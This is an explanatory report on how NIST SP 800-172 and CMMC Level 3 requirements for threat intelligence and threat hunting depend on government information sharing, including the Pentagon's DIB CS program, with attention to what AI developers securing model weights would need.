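# Threat intelligence and threat hunting under NIST SP 800-172, their dependence on government information sharing, and what AI developers would need

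## Why some security requirements need information from outside

NIST Special Publication 800-172 lists security requirements for companies, universities and other organizations outside the US federal government that hold sensitive federal information and are likely targets of skilled, well-funded intruders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published the first edition in February 2021 and a new one in May 2026. An organization can meet many of the requirements with its own people and equipment, but some do little good without outside information about what intruders are doing. US agencies run programs to supply that information.

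### Two layers of rules

NIST SP 800-172 sets out requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to protect. Much of it leaves the government's own computers because contractors process security clearances and health records for federal agencies and design satellites and weapons.

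An older publication, SP 800-171, sets the baseline requirements for contractors' systems that hold CUI. Those requirements deal mainly with keeping the information confidential, and *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), the first edition of SP 800-172, states that they are "not designed to address the APT". An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-resourced adversary, usually a state or a group working for one, that pursues a target over time by several routes, including hacking, physical access and deception. It may want to steal information, disrupt a mission, or just gain a foothold from which to do either later. It also adapts to whatever the defender does, so a defender who has prepared for past intrusions may not recognize a new one.

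SP 800-172 adds requirements to the base layer only for CUI associated with a "critical program" or a "high value asset". Agencies decide for themselves which programs and assets qualify. The Defense Department, for example, counts a program as critical if it significantly increases capabilities and mission effectiveness, or extends the useful life of an essential system. SP 800-172 justifies the extra requirements on the grounds that an APT is more likely to want this information, not that the information is more valuable in itself than other CUI.

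The extra requirements apply only when a federal agency writes them into a contract, grant or other agreement, and the agency may choose just some of them. Many contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, for details such as how often a contractor must repeat a check. The agency fills these in, preferably after talking to the contractor. A contractor can reduce the work by moving the sensitive information to an isolated part of its network, because the requirements then apply only to that part and whatever protects it.

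In the edition that replaced the first under the same title (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), agencies still select requirements, and NIST still does not expect them to select every one. In its notice of May 13, 2026, NIST listed expanded requirements on access control, network segmentation, asset management and supply chains among the main changes. The 2021 edition is still in use, however. The law firm Wiley pointed out on May 15, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), that the Pentagon had not yet adopted the revision for its contractor certification, whose highest level still uses 24 requirements from the 2021 edition.

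### What an organization can do alone

SP 800-172 assumes that an APT may get in despite the best protection. It therefore includes some requirements that make entry harder or limit what an intruder can reach, and others that help the defender notice an intruder who is already inside. A requirement's purpose affects how much outside help it needs.

An organization can meet the requirement for two-person approval on its own. Two qualified people must approve certain commands or changes before they take effect, and the organization rotates the duty to keep the same pair from colluding. The rule works the same way against a dishonest employee as against a foreign intelligence service that has stolen one employee's password, so a company can implement and test it without knowing which threat it faces.

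A company might be required to run a system that compares its network traffic with a list of internet addresses that intruders are known to use. The company can buy the equipment and staff it day and night, and an auditor can confirm that it runs. But the system will raise no alarm about an intruder whose addresses are missing from the list, and the company's own network can reveal only the addresses of intruders it has already caught. The requirement's value therefore comes almost entirely from information that somebody else collected.

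Some forms of detection need only inside knowledge. NIST SP 800-172 includes one in which the organization keeps an authoritative record of its approved hardware, software and settings, and automated tools compare the actual state of the systems with that record. An unknown device or an altered program shows up as a deviation, whoever put it there. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses only the tools already on the machine may cause no deviation at all. Knowing how such intruders behave helps a great deal in telling them apart from legitimate users.

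Staff training depends partly on outside information. A company can send its own employees fake phishing emails, but the exercises are supposed to follow current threat scenarios, and from its own experience a company knows only the attacks it has seen.

### Indicators, intelligence and hunting

An example shows the kind of information organizations share with each other. Suppose technicians at an aircraft parts maker examine a malfunctioning laptop and find a hidden program that contacts the same unfamiliar web domain every night. They work out that an intruder controls the domain and uses it to send the program instructions.

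The domain is now threat information, which *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016) defines as any information that might help an organization protect itself against a threat or detect it. More specifically, it is an indicator of compromise, a technical trace which suggests that an attack is coming, is under way or has already happened. A file's hash (a short string computed from its contents and used to identify it) or the subject line of a malicious email can also be an indicator.

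The parts maker passes the domain to a satellite company's security operations center (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organization's systems and respond to incidents. The SOC adds the domain to its list, so that any future contact sets off an alarm, and searches its stored records for past contact. The search finds a server that looked up the domain six weeks ago. Nobody at the satellite company had noticed, because a single lookup of an obscure domain is not suspicious unless one knows whose domain it is. Johnson and colleagues quote Tony Sager's description of the ideal outcome, in which sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". The domain reached the satellite company too late to prevent a break-in, but it let the company discover one that its own tools had not reported.

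An organization can have an outside firm run its SOC. Such a firm can monitor many customers at once, and Ross and colleagues note that the best ones watch individual devices deep inside the network as well as its edge. The firm can also use threat information from one customer to protect the others, because when it finds a threat in one network, it can search for the same threat in the rest.

Threat intelligence is threat information that someone has analyzed and put in the context needed to make a decision. In the example, an analyst might collect reports of the same domain from five companies and notice that all five supply one aircraft program, and that the intruder entered each company through the same model of remote-access device. The analyst's report would give the satellite company a reason to replace the device, whereas the domain alone would only give it something to search for.

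The report also describes the intruder's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which are how it behaves rather than the particular tools and addresses it uses. In this case, the intruder might enter through the remote-access device, copy an administrator's password and send data out at night. An intruder can register a new domain in minutes, but changing a practiced way of working takes longer. Johnson and colleagues count having to develop new TTPs among the burdens that sharing puts on attackers.

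Knowledge of TTPs is most useful for threat hunting, which means searching one's own systems for intruders that existing defenses have not reported. For example, a third company might find no trace of the domain in its records. Its hunters, having read the report, could then look for administrators who logged in through the remote-access device at odd hours, and find one whose account had contacted a different domain that was on nobody's list. Everyone else could then use that domain as a new indicator. Hunters can work without any tip, from their own sense of what looks wrong, but then they have far more to search.

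Johnson and colleagues warn that outside information is valuable only to the extent that the recipient can act on it, and that the recipient must first check that it is correct and relevant. If the satellite company had found no lookup of the domain, it could have concluded little more than that the domain was absent from its records. Indicators from other victims are useless against an intruder who sets up new domains and tools for every victim.

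### Why the question arises for AI developers

The most valuable thing a leading AI developer holds is probably its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, explains that stealing the weights avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and he can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Because RAND expected that future models might matter to national security, it included high-priority state operations among the threats, although discussions of commercial companies' security often leave them out.

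A company that trains a model at its own expense does not hold CUI merely because it holds the weights, and the requirements in SP 800-172 do not apply to it unless a federal agency puts them into an agreement with the company. The company may adopt them voluntarily, since the text is public and NIST allows it, but adopting a requirement to use threat intelligence does not give the company access to that intelligence.

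How much intelligence a developer would need depends on which attackers it is trying to detect. RAND sorted attacking operations into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should withstand operations of the grade with the same number.

| Grade | Kind of operation | Rough scale | Budget, up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
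| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people of varied professions, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
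| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, years | $1 billion | SL5 |

OC5 covers only the few operations to which the most capable states give the highest priority. Such a "top-tier state operation" has roughly the equivalent of 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art. It uses infrastructure and access that the state has built up over decades, and its team can tailor the work to a single organization. OC4 already includes much of what people usually mean by state hacking, and the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

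These figures are expert judgments, not measurements. RAND interviewed 32 people, including six national security officials and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies, and asked how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights would be for each grade of attacker. Eight of the 38 were rated probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for higher grades. The experts largely agreed about the lower grades but disagreed deeply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. The definition of SL5 is correspondingly cautious, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve it.

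*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July 2026 by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, reproduces the 2024 definitions unchanged. It renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and adds a parallel set, ISL1 to ISL5, for the techniques and know-how behind the models. Others have also adopted SL5 as a design target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes the term from RAND's 2024 report and sets out requirements for reaching it.

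RAND included SP 800-171, along with future adoption of the Pentagon certification that draws on SP 800-172, in its benchmark for SL3, which is two levels below the top and is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders. The levels are cumulative, so a developer aiming at SL5 would still need those measures, but by RAND's assessment it would also need many more. Some of these would have to go beyond network monitoring, because RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. A list of hostile domains, for example, does not help against a bribed employee who has authorized access.

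Still, outside intelligence may matter more as attackers get better. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If they are right, a developer that learns only from public reports is preparing for an unrepresentative sample of attacks. Government's ability to fill this gap depends on whether it knows of intrusions that victims miss, whether the information it can share would reveal an operation built for a single target, and whether AI developers can obtain that information.

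## What the requirements say and where they rely on outside sources

Six requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 cover detecting intruders and learning from what happened to others. Their numbers end in "e", for "enhanced", to distinguish them from similarly numbered requirements in SP 800-171. SP 800-172 places all six under a strategy called "damage-limiting operations", so they matter mainly once an intruder has got past the outer defenses.

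Each requirement consists of a sentence, often with blanks to fill in, and a discussion that explains it and gives examples. Only the sentence binds a contractor, but the six requirements mention government intelligence only in their discussions. To check compliance, an assessor can examine documents and records, interview staff and test equipment.

### The security operations center and its software

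Under 3.6.1e, an organization must establish and maintain a security operations center (SOC). The only blank to fill in is the SOC's operating hours. SP 800-172 describes a SOC that gathers data from the edge of the network, from devices such as routers, and from software on individual computers. Its analysts look at these data together because a login that seems harmless on one machine may look odd next to a large file transfer from another.

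An assessor can check most of this on site, using staffing records to see who was on duty and a staged event to see whether an alert reaches an analyst. But a SOC can pass and still have little idea what to look for. Without outside information, its analysts may well notice an account that suddenly copies thousands of files, but they would probably miss a single domain lookup like the one at the satellite company.

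Under 3.11.3e, the organization must use "advanced automation and analytics capabilities" to help analysts predict and identify risks. The requirement has no blanks for the organization to fill in. It exists because even a well-staffed SOC may be unable to keep up with the output of its own tools. SP 800-172 lists effects on the adversary for most requirements, such as exposing or delaying him, but lists "no direct effects" for this one, presumably because the software does nothing to an intruder until somebody acts on its results.

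Software of this kind can find unusual events without a tip from outside, but unusual events are common. Suppose a company records 200,000 logins a day, and one is an intruder's. Software that flags 99 percent of intruders' logins and only 0.1 percent of legitimate ones would still flag about 200 legitimate logins. Analysts would have to work through about that many alerts every day, even when there is no intruder. If another victim has told them that the intruder comes in through one model of remote-access device and works between midnight and four in the morning, they can start with the few alerts that fit. An assessor would find the same software working as designed whether or not the company had received that warning.

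### Threat intelligence in planning

A risk assessment estimates which threats an organization faces, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they would do. Requirement 3.11.1e requires the organization to use threat intelligence in its risk assessment, and to use the result to guide the design of systems and their security, the choice of security products, monitoring, threat hunting, and response and recovery. The requirement leaves a blank for the sources of the intelligence, and sets no standard for how recent the intelligence must be or how closely it must relate to the organization's line of work.

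The effect on a company's spending can be large. A contractor that can afford only one big security project this year might choose better email filtering because public reports on cybercrime show that many criminals use email. Unless it sees a report like the one on remote-access devices in the earlier example, it has no reason to think it is planning for the wrong adversary.

An assessor can ask for the risk assessment and the list of sources, and look for decisions that the intelligence changed. A neighboring requirement, 3.11.4e, makes this easier by requiring the organization to record in its security plan which security solution it chose, why it chose it and what risk it identified. Under SP 800-172, a reader of the plan should be able to trace each choice back to a threat. An assessor can use these records to check whether the organization used the intelligence it had, but not to find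 out what intelligence it was missing.

Defenses also go out of date, so 3.11.5e requires the organization to assess whether its security solutions are still effective, at a frequency specified in the blank and "based on current and accumulated threat intelligence". For example, a company may have had good reason to protect remote logins with codes sent by text message when it bought the system, but it should reconsider when it learns that intruders have been intercepting such codes. "Accumulated" means that older intelligence counts too, which makes sense because an adversary may return to a method it has not used for years.

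An assessor would check when the reviews took place and what information they used. If the company has received no new information since the last review, it compares the same defenses with the same threats and will tend to reach the same conclusion, even if its paperwork is in perfect order.

### Outside indicators

Of the six binding sentences, only the one in 3.14.6e mentions external organizations. It requires an organization to use "threat indicator information and effective mitigations" from outside sources to guide its intrusion detection and threat hunting, and it leaves a blank for the names of those sources. An indicator helps the organization find out whether an intruder is present. The mitigation that comes with it is a measure against the threat, such as switching off a vulnerable feature, and may keep the intruder from returning.

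Possible suppliers of threat information include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which is an association of such teams, and the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program (DIB CS Program), through which the Pentagon and its contractors exchange threat information. SP 800-172 also states that unclassified indicators "based on classified information" are "available to qualified nonfederal organizations from government sources", in a form they can readily load into their intrusion detection systems.

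The idea is that an agency may learn by secret means that a domain belongs to an intruder, and can release the domain without revealing how it found out. A contractor could then search for something that no company had discovered, which would be an advantage over public sources. But the statement is part of the discussion, so it gives a contractor no right to receive anything. Ross and colleagues do not define "qualified" there either, or say how many such indicators there are or how quickly they arrive.

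The Pentagon has issued guidance on assessing 3.14.6e, and ND-ISAC, an information-sharing group for the defense industry, reproduces part of it. One way to meet the requirement is to subscribe to threat intelligence feeds, which regularly deliver indicators and reports for people or machines to read. An outside firm may do the work, but the contract has to make clear who is responsible for what. The company should also be able to show that its tools can act on sample indicators, such as an internet address or a file hash, and find them on its systems.

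The test can use any known hash, so passing it does not show whether the company's feeds contain indicators of the intruders targeting the company.

### Threat hunting

Requirement 3.11.2e, on threat hunting, has one blank for when the organization hunts (at a set frequency, after certain events, or both) and another for which systems it searches. The hunters look for indicators of compromise and try to "detect, track, and disrupt threats that evade existing controls". The goal in SP 800-172 is to do this as early in an attack as possible and to measurably improve the speed and accuracy of the organization's responses.

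The choice of systems can determine whether a hunt finds the intruder. Elsewhere in the 2021 edition, Ross and colleagues warn that intruders can use compromised building controls, factory machines and other connected devices as a base for attacking the computers that hold CUI. Most such devices keep no logs, and nobody monitors them. If the blank covers only office computers, hunters may search those thoroughly and never look at the device the intruder is using. Adding the device to the list helps little if it has kept no logs.

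An assessor can ask what the hunters searched for, where they searched and what they did with their findings. A hunt that found nothing is hard to interpret, because there may have been no intruder or the hunters may have looked for the wrong thing. Outside intelligence reduces this ambiguity somewhat, since a search for a particular group's known habits can provide some evidence of whether that group was present.

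Ross and colleagues note that hunters may also discover new indicators and may share them with other companies, industry groups and government. Sharing is optional, so a company can meet the requirement without passing on anything, although other terms in its contract may oblige it to report an incident.

### What an organization can learn from its own network

Some other requirements in SP 800-172 reduce the need for outside information. Under 3.14.2e, the organization monitors its systems continuously for suspicious behavior, and one example in the discussion requires no knowledge of any adversary. If someone logs in at a workstation inside the building while the door records show that this person is not there, something is wrong, whether the intruder's tools are old or new.

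Under 3.13.3e, a company also uses technical and procedural means to mislead adversaries, for example by leaving false passwords where an intruder is likely to find them. No legitimate user has a reason to try them, so any attempt is a strong sign of an intruder. A more elaborate trap diverts the intruder's software into an imitation of the real network, where the company can watch how it behaves. If the intruder falls for the trap, the company gains some threat intelligence of its own about the adversary it cares about.

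Another approach, required by 3.14.4e, is to reinstall selected systems periodically from a trusted copy. This removes malicious software even if no one has detected it. Ross and colleagues mention this as an advantage because it is often hard to establish that a system has been compromised. However, the trusted copy must be clean, and an intruder who still has a working password can log in again.

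These three measures let a company detect some threats without outside intelligence. But they are optional, and the most prominent program that uses SP 800-172 includes none of them.

### How the Pentagon fills in the blanks

That program is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which contractors need for certain Pentagon contracts. Level 3, its highest level, has 24 requirements, including all six on detection and intelligence. It omits the ones on continuous monitoring for suspicious behavior, deception and periodic reinstallation, though contractors still have to do the more basic monitoring in SP 800-171. The Pentagon's regulation fills in the blanks in the Level 3 requirements, so they are the same for every contractor.

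| Requirement | Duty | Blank in the 2021 edition | What CMMC Level 3 specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6.1e | Run a SOC | Operating hours | 24 hours a day, 7 days a week; staff may be remote or on call |
| 3.11.1e | Use threat intelligence in risk assessment | Sources | At a minimum open or commercial sources, plus any DoD-provided sources |
| 3.11.2e | Hunt for threats | Frequency or triggering event; systems to search | Ongoing but at irregular times, or when indications warrant; organizational systems |
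| 3.11.3e | Use automation and analytics | None | Nothing to fill in |
| 3.11.5e | Reassess security solutions | Frequency | At least once a year, or on receiving relevant threat information, or after a relevant incident |
| 3.14.6e | Use outside indicators and mitigations | External organizations | At a minimum open or commercial sources, plus any DoD-provided sources |

Open sources are those that anyone can read, such as a security firm's blog or a public warning from a government agency. Commercial sources cost money. A contractor must use one or the other, along with any information the Defense Department (DoD) provides. The word "any" means that the DoD does not have to provide anything. A contractor that receives nothing from the DoD can still meet both requirements with a commercial feed, or even with public reports alone if it uses them properly.

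Contractors therefore depend on government intelligence in practice, although the requirements do not formally demand it. No contractor fails Level 3 because an agency withheld its indicators. This is fair, since a company should not lose a certificate, and perhaps a contract, because of an agency's decision or delay. But it means that two contractors can hold the same certificate even if one receives timely warnings about the group targeting it and the other has only public reports, which the intruders can also read.

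The wording of the hunting requirement makes outside information matter even more. ND-ISAC's *CMMC Requirement RA.L3-3.11.2E* gives it as "on an on-going aperiodic basis or when indications warrant". "Aperiodic" means without a fixed schedule, so intruders cannot predict when a hunt will happen. But the wording sets no minimum number of hunts, and on a literal reading the "or" lets a company hunt only when it has signs of trouble. Many of those signs come from other organizations, so a company that hears little from outside may rarely hunt, even though hunting is meant to find the intruders its own alarms have missed.

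The reassessments under 3.11.5e also depend on outside information, though to a lesser degree. New threat information is one reason to reassess defenses, so a contractor that receives relevant information often may do so several times a year, while one that receives none and knows of no incident can wait for the annual review.

### One indicator from arrival to risk assessment

A hypothetical case shows how the requirements work together. A company designs sonar parts for the Navy. In September, an industry group sends it an internet address and explains that an intruder used the address from March to May to collect stolen files. The group also recommends switching off the old file-transfer feature that the intruder used to get in. Receiving and using this information falls under 3.14.6e.

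The SOC adds the address to its detection tools but gets no alerts. This is expected if the intruder stopped using the address in May, because an alarm on new traffic cannot detect earlier connections. So the company's hunters search the stored records, as part of their work under 3.11.2e, and find that a file server sent three gigabytes to the address at 2 a.m. on April 9.

A match is not yet proof, because an address can be reassigned and many websites may share one. The hunters check that the date falls within the period in the note. They find that none of the company's own software had a reason to contact the address, and that the file-transfer feature was switched on.

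Next they need to know how far the intruder got. The analytics software under 3.11.3e helps them search for similar activity elsewhere, and they learn that a maintenance account logged in to the server ten minutes before the transfer. In June the same account logged in to two other machines, which then began to contact a different address that was not on any list. The intruder is still in the network, using a new address.

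The company would have achieved nothing by blocking only the address it was given. Disconnecting only the file server now would warn the intruder, who could still use the other two machines. The company's incident response team, maintained under 3.6.2e, first copies the evidence so that investigators can rely on it later. It then disconnects all three machines at the same time, disables the maintenance account and switches off the file-transfer feature. Finally, it rebuilds the machines from trusted copies and changes the passwords that the intruder may have seen. The hunters keep watching because they cannot be sure they have found every way in.

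The company sends the second address to the industry group, along with a description of how the intruder used the maintenance account. Other members can now do what the company did in September, but with an address that the intruder was using until yesterday. This step helps others more than any other step does, though it helps the company least, and it is the only step that the six requirements leave to the company's discretion.

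After this finding, the company asks under 3.11.5e why its defenses failed and concludes that nobody was watching maintenance accounts at night. Its risk assessment under 3.11.1e had treated these accounts as a minor concern. The company now rates the risk higher, restricts the accounts to certain hours and machines, and records its reasons in the security plan.

Much of this depends on luck and timing. If the company had kept its network records for only 90 days, the September search would have reached back only to June and missed the April connection. If the note had arrived in April, the company might have stopped most of the theft. Without the note, nothing in the case would have prompted a search for that address. The hunters might have found the maintenance account on their own, but an assessor who visited in August would have found a SOC, working software and records of past hunts,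 and might have had no reason to withhold a pass.

### What Revision 3 changes

NIST called the May 2026 edition of SP 800-172 Revision 3, skipping Revisions 1 and 2, so that its number would match Revision 3 of SP 800-171. NIST did not list threat intelligence or hunting among the main changes, but the draft rearranged both considerably.

Ross and colleagues published that draft on September 29, 2025 and took comments until January 16, 2026, so its numbers and wording are not necessarily those of the final edition. In NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025), as the draft is called, five requirements deal directly with threat information:

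| Draft requirement | Duty | Blanks |
|---|---|---|
| 03.11.01E | Run a threat awareness program that can share threat intelligence across organizations | None |
| 03.11.02E | Maintain a threat-hunting capability and use it regularly | Frequency |
| 03.11.08E | Keep determining the current threat environment | Means |
| 03.11.09E | Discover, collect and distribute indicators of compromise | Recipients within the organization; sources |
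| 03.11.12E | Use automated mechanisms for sharing threat intelligence | None |

Of the draft's changes, the threat awareness program matters most for reliance on outside sources. The 2021 edition required an organization to use threat intelligence, which it could do by reading what others had written. The draft requires "a cross-organization information-sharing capability", which suggests a two-way exchange. NIST describes sharing between a company and the government and within groups with many members, and adds that some threat information may require special agreements and protection. A company that only subscribes to a threat feed might have trouble showing that it meets this requirement, depending on how strictly an assessor reads it.

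The draft removes the blank in the hunting requirement where an agency could name an event that would trigger a hunt, leaving only the blank for a frequency. If the Pentagon adopted this wording and filled in a frequency, a contractor would have to hunt even when it had heard of no threat, though it would still need some idea of what to look for.

The draft's requirement on indicators, 03.11.09E, largely overlaps with 3.14.6e. It adds a duty to pass indicators to named people or roles within the organization, which guards against warnings going unread. It drops the explicit duty to use outside mitigations, though these appear in the discussion of the threat awareness program. The discussion of 03.11.09E again names the Pentagon's program as a possible source but omits the 2021 sentence about unclassified indicators derived from classified information.

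The main benefit of automated sharing is speed. When organizations use common formats, a monitoring tool can load an indicator moments after it arrives, without anyone copying it by hand. This is most useful against an intruder who uses the same address to attack several victims within a short time.

The draft drops the separate requirement to reassess defenses, 3.11.5e, which NIST considers covered by the threat awareness program, the analytics requirement and several requirements in SP 800-171. The draft also warns that a sophisticated adversary may be able to retrain analytics software to classify malicious activity as harmless, so NIST wants people to monitor the results. A new requirement, 03.06.03E, has the organization analyze suspected adversary behavior, including behavior in a deception environment if it has one. This gives somewhat more weight to intelligence that an organization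 can gather itself.

*Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) accompanies the final edition and replaces the 2022 assessment procedures. CMMC Level 3 still used the earlier edition of the requirements in May 2026, according to *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements*. If the Pentagon adopts Revision 3, and the final wording on sharing resembles the draft's, contractors will need a relationship with other organizations, not just a subscription. Membership in a private group could still be enough, and no agency would have to give them anything.

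## How the Pentagon and NSA pass threat information to contractors

SP 800-172 gives contractors no right to government intelligence, but the Pentagon offers them some, mainly through the voluntary Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity (DIB CS) Program. The DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE), an office in the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), runs the program day to day. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US defense systems, offers contractors separate services that draw on its own intelligence.

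Part 236 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the collection of US agencies' standing rules, governs the program. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Department of Defense (DoD) Defense Industrial Base (DIB) Cybersecurity (CS) Activities* (2015), gives the text as of June 2026. The rule also requires contractors to report certain cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering them, whether or not they belong to the program.

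### Who may join

To join, a contractor must sign an agreement with the government and own or operate a "covered contractor information system". This is an unclassified system that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information, which is roughly the CUI a contractor receives from the Defense Department or produces for it. Subcontractors can also join. A small machine shop that keeps controlled drawings of a missile bracket on its own server qualifies, but a company that only sells the Pentagon office chairs does not. AI developers must meet the same requirements.

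A shipping company that moves military supplies must report incidents if the Pentagon has designated its service as "operationally critical support", but it cannot join unless it also holds covered defense information. A commenter on the 2024 version of the rule objected to this gap. The Department of Defense (2024) replied that it would refer ineligible applicants to other agencies.

The program's entry conditions used to be much stricter. The Pentagon started the program as a pilot in 2008 and established it by rule in 2012. At that point, the program admitted only cleared contractors that could also safeguard classified information. A cleared contractor is a company that the department has allowed to access classified information so it can bid for or carry out defense work. The Pentagon estimated that about 2,650 companies met both conditions.

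An interim rule in the Federal Register (2015) opened the program to all cleared contractors, then about 8,500. They no longer needed secure storage and encryption arrangements to join, though they still needed them to receive classified information electronically. The rule also made incident reporting mandatory for contractors outside the program, as Congress had required. The final rule (Department of Defense, 2016) specified that companies needed a facility clearance of at least the Secret level, which covers the organization rather than an individual employee.

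That condition kept out many of the companies the program was supposed to protect, since a company needs no clearance to hold unclassified information. Applications rose from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, and the share from ineligible contractors rose from 10 to 45 percent. The department also worried that small contractors, which have less to spend on security, gave adversaries a way in. The 2024 rule, in force since April 11 of that year, removed the clearance condition for membership. The department estimated that this added 68,000 eligible contractors to the existing 12,000. The total of 80,000 is an upper limit because it counts companies with the reporting clause in their contracts, and some of those may hold no covered information.

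Few of the companies that may be eligible have joined. The Department of Defense expected membership to grow from about 1,000 to 1,780 in the first year after the change, 2,580 in the second and 8,000 in the ninth. In May 2026, just over two years after the change, DCISE's director, Terry Kalka, said in an interview that the program had 1,300 member companies (Host, 2026, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*). That is about half the second-year forecast and less than 2 percent of the companies that may be eligible.

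The program had also stopped admitting new contractors for a time, which Host calls a "brief pause" without giving its dates or a reason. DC3 announced on April 3, 2026, that it was welcoming new members, according to DC3's *Partnership Ecosystem*, and it had more than 1,200 industry partners at the time. The pause may account for some of the shortfall, but if it was brief, it probably does not account for most of it.

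### What a member agrees to

A company applies, and the Pentagon checks that it is eligible before letting it read the Framework Agreement, the standard contract between the government and each member. One commenter asked the department to publish the agreement so that companies could check whether they could comply before applying, but the department kept the eligibility check first. The company also names the employees who will deal with the program, and the government verifies their details. Membership is free, apart from a digital certificate for encrypted email, which the department said costs about $175. The 2024 rule stopped requiring this certificate for incident reports, but in 2026 DC3 still asked new members to have one.

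Under the agreement, both sides commit to sharing cybersecurity information regularly and "to the greatest extent possible". Members receive "government furnished information", which includes threat information and advice on security practices. The rule sets no minimum amount, and either side can limit its participation or leave at any time. Members do not have to use the information they receive, and if they do, it is at their own risk and expense.

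Unless members get special permission, the rule lets them use the information only on US-based systems that hold covered defense information or provide operationally critical support. But SP 800-172 advises companies to isolate sensitive information in a small part of the network. Read literally, the rule would stop a company that has done so from loading the government's indicators into the sensors that monitor the rest of its network, where an intruder may well start.

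Inside the company, only US citizens who need the information may see it. The company may not pass it to outsiders, even those with a security clearance, unless the government agrees. An aircraft manufacturer that receives a warning about one of its suppliers' remote-access devices therefore cannot simply forward it to the supplier. The supplier has to join the program itself, or the manufacturer has to ask the government for permission.

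Many companies hire an outside firm to run their SOC, and the government must approve that firm too. The member identifies the firm to the government, which decides whether the firm is eligible and can protect the information. The firm then signs a binding agreement and may use the information only as the government has authorized. It cannot use government information received through one customer to search other customers' networks unless the authorization covers those networks. Members also may not build the information into products they sell.

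The rule does not explain these limits, but they presumably exist because an intruder will stop using a domain after learning that defenders know about it, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

### What contractors have to report, and what they may report

When a contractor discovers an incident that affects a covered system, the information on it, or the operationally critical support the contractor provides, it must look for evidence of what the intruder reached and report the incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours. It must also send DC3 any malicious software it isolates, and keep copies of the affected systems and relevant network traffic for at least 90 days in case the department wants them. Subcontractors report directly to the department and give the incident number to the company above them in the contract chain.

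One commenter on the 2015 rule questioned whether the 72-hour deadline was practical. The Department of Defense answered that the program had used this deadline since the 2008 pilot, and that contractors could report what they knew and add the rest later. But the 72 hours begin only when the contractor discovers the intrusion. A contractor that takes a year to discover an intruder can therefore comply with the rule and still report the break-in a year and three days after it happened.

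Voluntary reports cover almost everything else, such as a phishing email that nobody opened. The table compares the two kinds of report, using the rule and guidance in DC3's *DoD-Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment (DCISE)*.

| | Mandatory report | Voluntary report |
|---|---|---|
| Typical content | An incident affecting a covered system, covered defense information or operationally critical support | Suspected APT activity, scanning, phishing emails, suspicious files, break-ins that did not affect Pentagon information |
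| Deadline | 72 hours after discovery | None |
| Depends on membership | No | No, though the program particularly encourages members to report |
| Who learns the company's name | US government and law enforcement agencies with access to the report | Only those the company agrees to |

The last row matters to companies because a contractor may worry that customers or competitors will hear about a break-in, or that the department will remember it when awarding the next contract. In the Host interview, Kalka says anonymous sharing has built trust among members.

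The government can also use the information more freely than members can. Members agree to use the program's data only for defense. The government may use a mandatory report for any lawful government purpose, subject to other legal restrictions. It can also release other information from a contractor to criminal and counterintelligence investigators, to organizations whose missions the threat may affect, and to those who can help deal with an incident. During the 2016 rulemaking, a commenter proposed limiting the government to cybersecurity purposes. The department refused because the underlying statutes also authorize uses such as law enforcement and counterintelligence.

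Recent changes to the Pentagon's certification program have not affected contractors' duty to report incidents. In July 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), suspended the outside assessments due to start that November, along with later milestones, for a 60-day review. The law firm Taft noted in *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* that contractors still had to follow existing cybersecurity clauses, including the one on incident reports.

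### From an intercepted message to an alarm

Suppose NSA intercepts a message in which the manager of a state hacking group tells his staff to use a certain domain against makers of ship radar. NSA now knows the domain, who is using it, which industry is at risk and roughly when the attack will come. It also has to keep the interception secret, because the group will change how it communicates if it realizes that someone is reading its messages.

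Before an uncleared radar company can receive any of this, someone has to separate the useful information from everything that would reveal the interception. Pentagon staff use a security classification guide to decide which facts are classified. In this case they might release only the domain and recommend blocking it. If only a few people in the group knew of the domain, even releasing the domain could expose the source, and the agency might release nothing.

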